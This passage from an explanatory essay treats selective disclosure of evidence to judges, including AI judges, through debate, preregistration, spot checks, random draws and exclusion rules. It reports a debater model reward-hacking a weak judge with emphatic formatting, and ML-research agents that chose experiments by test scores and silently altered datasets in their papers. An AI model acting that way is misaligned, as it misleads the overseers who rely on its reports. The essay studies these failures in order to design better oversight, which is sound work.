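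Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a limit on the length of his criticism, he won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that even under the final limits of up to 150 words, he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained irrefutable flaws. The limits kept the contest balanced but may also have excluded useful criticism. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, hacking began sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for it. These experiments support letting an opponent point out flaws, but because the judge always saw Alice's whole solution, they don't test whether an opponent can make up for evidence that nobody shows.

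### Opening the pool

Another approach is to make the advocate commit to its evidence before seeing it. In *preregistration*, researchers record their question, sample size and planned analysis before they collect the data. In the running example, an advocate would have to name five items before looking at any of them. The five would then be a random draw, and the naive judge would be right to give 0.884 if all five were favourable.

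A *trial registry* is a public list of studies that their sponsors have started or plan to start. It doesn't include their results, but readers can see how many results to expect and draw conclusions when some are missing. The antidepressant trials showed that a registry works only if somebody compares the published results with the original plan.

When researchers haven't registered a plan, they can at least report how many tests they ran. If there is no real effect and they run *k* independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of *p* or less is

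$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence if it comes from the only test. If it is the lowest of 20, a result at least that strong would occur 18% of the time by chance. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell these situations apart. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* adds that having more data always gives the presenter a strategic advantage, so presenters may collect too much just to have more to choose from, especially when data are easy to collect. Data are often easy to collect for an AI agent that can repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

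An agent's work can at least leave a complete record, which most human research doesn't. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that do machine-learning research and write the papers, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a classification task so that the systems couldn't rely on memorised results, then looked for four problems: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only favourable experiments.

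Both systems used test results to help choose which experiments to report, favoring those that scored well on the test data even when their training or validation results were weak. They also sometimes made their own datasets, or used only part of the ones supplied, and didn't mention this in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect these problems. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also read the logs and code. Even the higher accuracy is not enough to condemn a paper without further checks. If the model is equally accurate on sound and flawed papers, and one paper in ten is flawed, only about 24% of the papers it flags will actually be flawed.

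The environment in which the agent runs should write the log automatically, because an agent that chooses what to record is still selecting evidence. The designer also has to stop the agent from running experiments outside that environment and reporting only the best results. Long logs are another problem, because the overseer may read only the parts that the agent's report points to.

### Spot checks and random draws

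Selected evidence passes every fact-check, so checking individual items can increase the judge's error if the judge takes a successful check as a sign that the whole case is sound.

One small experiment tested this with older language models. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented continents three times, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge had not read the descriptions of the continents, but it could ask another model whether they supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

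| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that test had only 39 debates, too few to show that 20 checks are better than none.

The judges' mistakes had two main causes. The smaller judge got some debates right without checks but wrong with them. In about 80% of these, it had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then given that side too much credit. The larger judge more often checked a broadly correct statement by the honest debater that the checking model rejected over a detail. A better checking model would reduce the second kind of mistake but not the first, because the statement checked in those cases was true.

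Spot checks are much more useful when they draw new items from the whole pool. Suppose the advocate in the running example shows five favourable items, and the judge then draws three of the 20 at random and finds all three unfavourable. The correct probability is 0.25, but a judge who adds the three to the advocate's five and treats all eight as random gets 0.69. The judge has to give the random items most of the weight or ignore the advocate's selection.

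Advocates may accept random selection if the judge is suspicious enough. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who picks one of several policies and a responder who must accept it or keep things as they are. In their example, each of eight policies has a value *x* drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder, so both gain if *x* is below 2. A policy picked at random is worth 1 to each on average.

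If the responder can never assess a policy, the proposer always picks the one with the highest *x*, which averages 2.72 when there are eight policies. The responder would lose by accepting, so it refuses. Four policies are enough to cause this, because the highest *x* then averages 2.08.

Suppose the responder can assess the proposal a quarter of the time, and the proposer doesn't know when. The proposer then offers a policy that benefits both in about 84% of cases, but the responder still accepts only about 34% of proposals overall. Ali and colleagues compare the average gains under different rules.

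| How the policy is chosen | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Random choice | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Proposer promises to offer only policies that benefit both, when there are any | 1.47 | 0.53 |

The proposer gains about 55% by giving up the choice. The proposer would gain even more from a binding promise, but a responder who can't assess the policies can't check whether the proposer is keeping it. A random choice is easier to verify, for example with a public lottery.

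The same reasoning applies to evidence if the judge knows how the advocate selects it. In the running example, when the claim is true, such a judge assigns it an average probability of 0.59 after a random draw of five items, compared with 0.51 after the advocate's own selection. An advocate who knows that the claim is true therefore does better with the random draw, while one who knows that it is false does better by selecting. Offering every advocate a random draw is useful even when some refuse, because refusal is evidence that the claim is false. The offer doesn't work with a naive judge, which assigns 0.88 after five favourable items whether they were selected or drawn at random, so no advocate has a reason to accept the draw.

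### Keeping evidence from the judge

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. The usual explanation is that jurors make mistakes when reasoning about complicated or emotional evidence. Posner adds that exclusion saves money, because parties are less likely to look for evidence they expect the court to reject.

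*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2017) shows that excluding evidence can be worthwhile even with a perfectly rational jury. In its example, a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video makes guilt somewhat less likely, although he could have driven to the shop in time. The jury can also draw an inference from his decision to show the video, but that inference depends on which defendants the jury expects to show such a video.

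Suppose the jury thinks that only innocent defendants would show the video. An innocent defendant may fear that the jury will see it as a prepared alibi, and so withhold it. A guilty one may guess the jury's view correctly and show it. The jury then becomes more confident of innocence exactly when the defendant is guilty. Everyone reasons consistently from their beliefs about the others, but those beliefs don't match. Strong evidence avoids this problem because it helps the defendant whatever the jury believes about his motives. Bull and Watson therefore conclude that courts may do well to exclude weak evidence whose meaning depends heavily on who would choose to show it.

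They also consider allowing two items only if the party presents them together, which can help when each is weak alone but the pair is strong. A similar rule makes selection harder. Suppose a moderator in the running example divides the pool into ten random pairs, and the advocate must show two whole pairs. The advocate can find two entirely favourable pairs for 92% of true claims but only 49% of false ones, so four favourable items justify a probability of 0.65. They would justify 0.50 if the advocate could pick four items individually. A naive judge would say 0.84 in both cases, but under the pairing rule would see four favourable items much less often when the claim is false.

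Excluding evidence is also a way of selecting it, so the rule for excluding it should not depend on which side an item favours. Someone other than the judge also needs to apply the rule. Posner points out that a judge sitting without a jury has to see an item to decide whether to exclude it, and probably can't then ignore it. A designer of AI judges can easily avoid this by having a separate model screen the evidence and pass only the admitted items to the judge.

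### Which rule to use

If someone neutral can access the pool of evidence, a random draw should usually be the first choice, because it matches the judge's training and needs no correction. The other rules are for cases where no neutral person can access the pool, the evidence doesn't exist yet, or only the advocates know what to look for.

| Situation | Rule to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
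| A neutral party can reach the whole pool | Random draw | The judge doesn't add the advocate's items at face value |
| Nobody has collected the evidence yet | Preregistration and a public registry | Somebody compares the final report with the plan |
| An AI agent produces the evidence | Automatic logs of every run, with the code | The agent can't edit the log or run experiments elsewhere |
| Two parties want opposite verdicts and the judge has time | Opposed advocates, each allowed at least half the pool | Similar resources, and no shared interest in hiding something |
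| Two parties want opposite verdicts and the judge has little time | Places tied in advance to particular items | Advocates can't substitute items or transfer unused attention |
| One advocate controls a closed pool | Offer a random draw | The judge allows for selection when the advocate refuses |
| Items are weak and their meaning depends on who would show them | Exclusion, or admission only in fixed groups | A separate gatekeeper applies the same rule to both sides |
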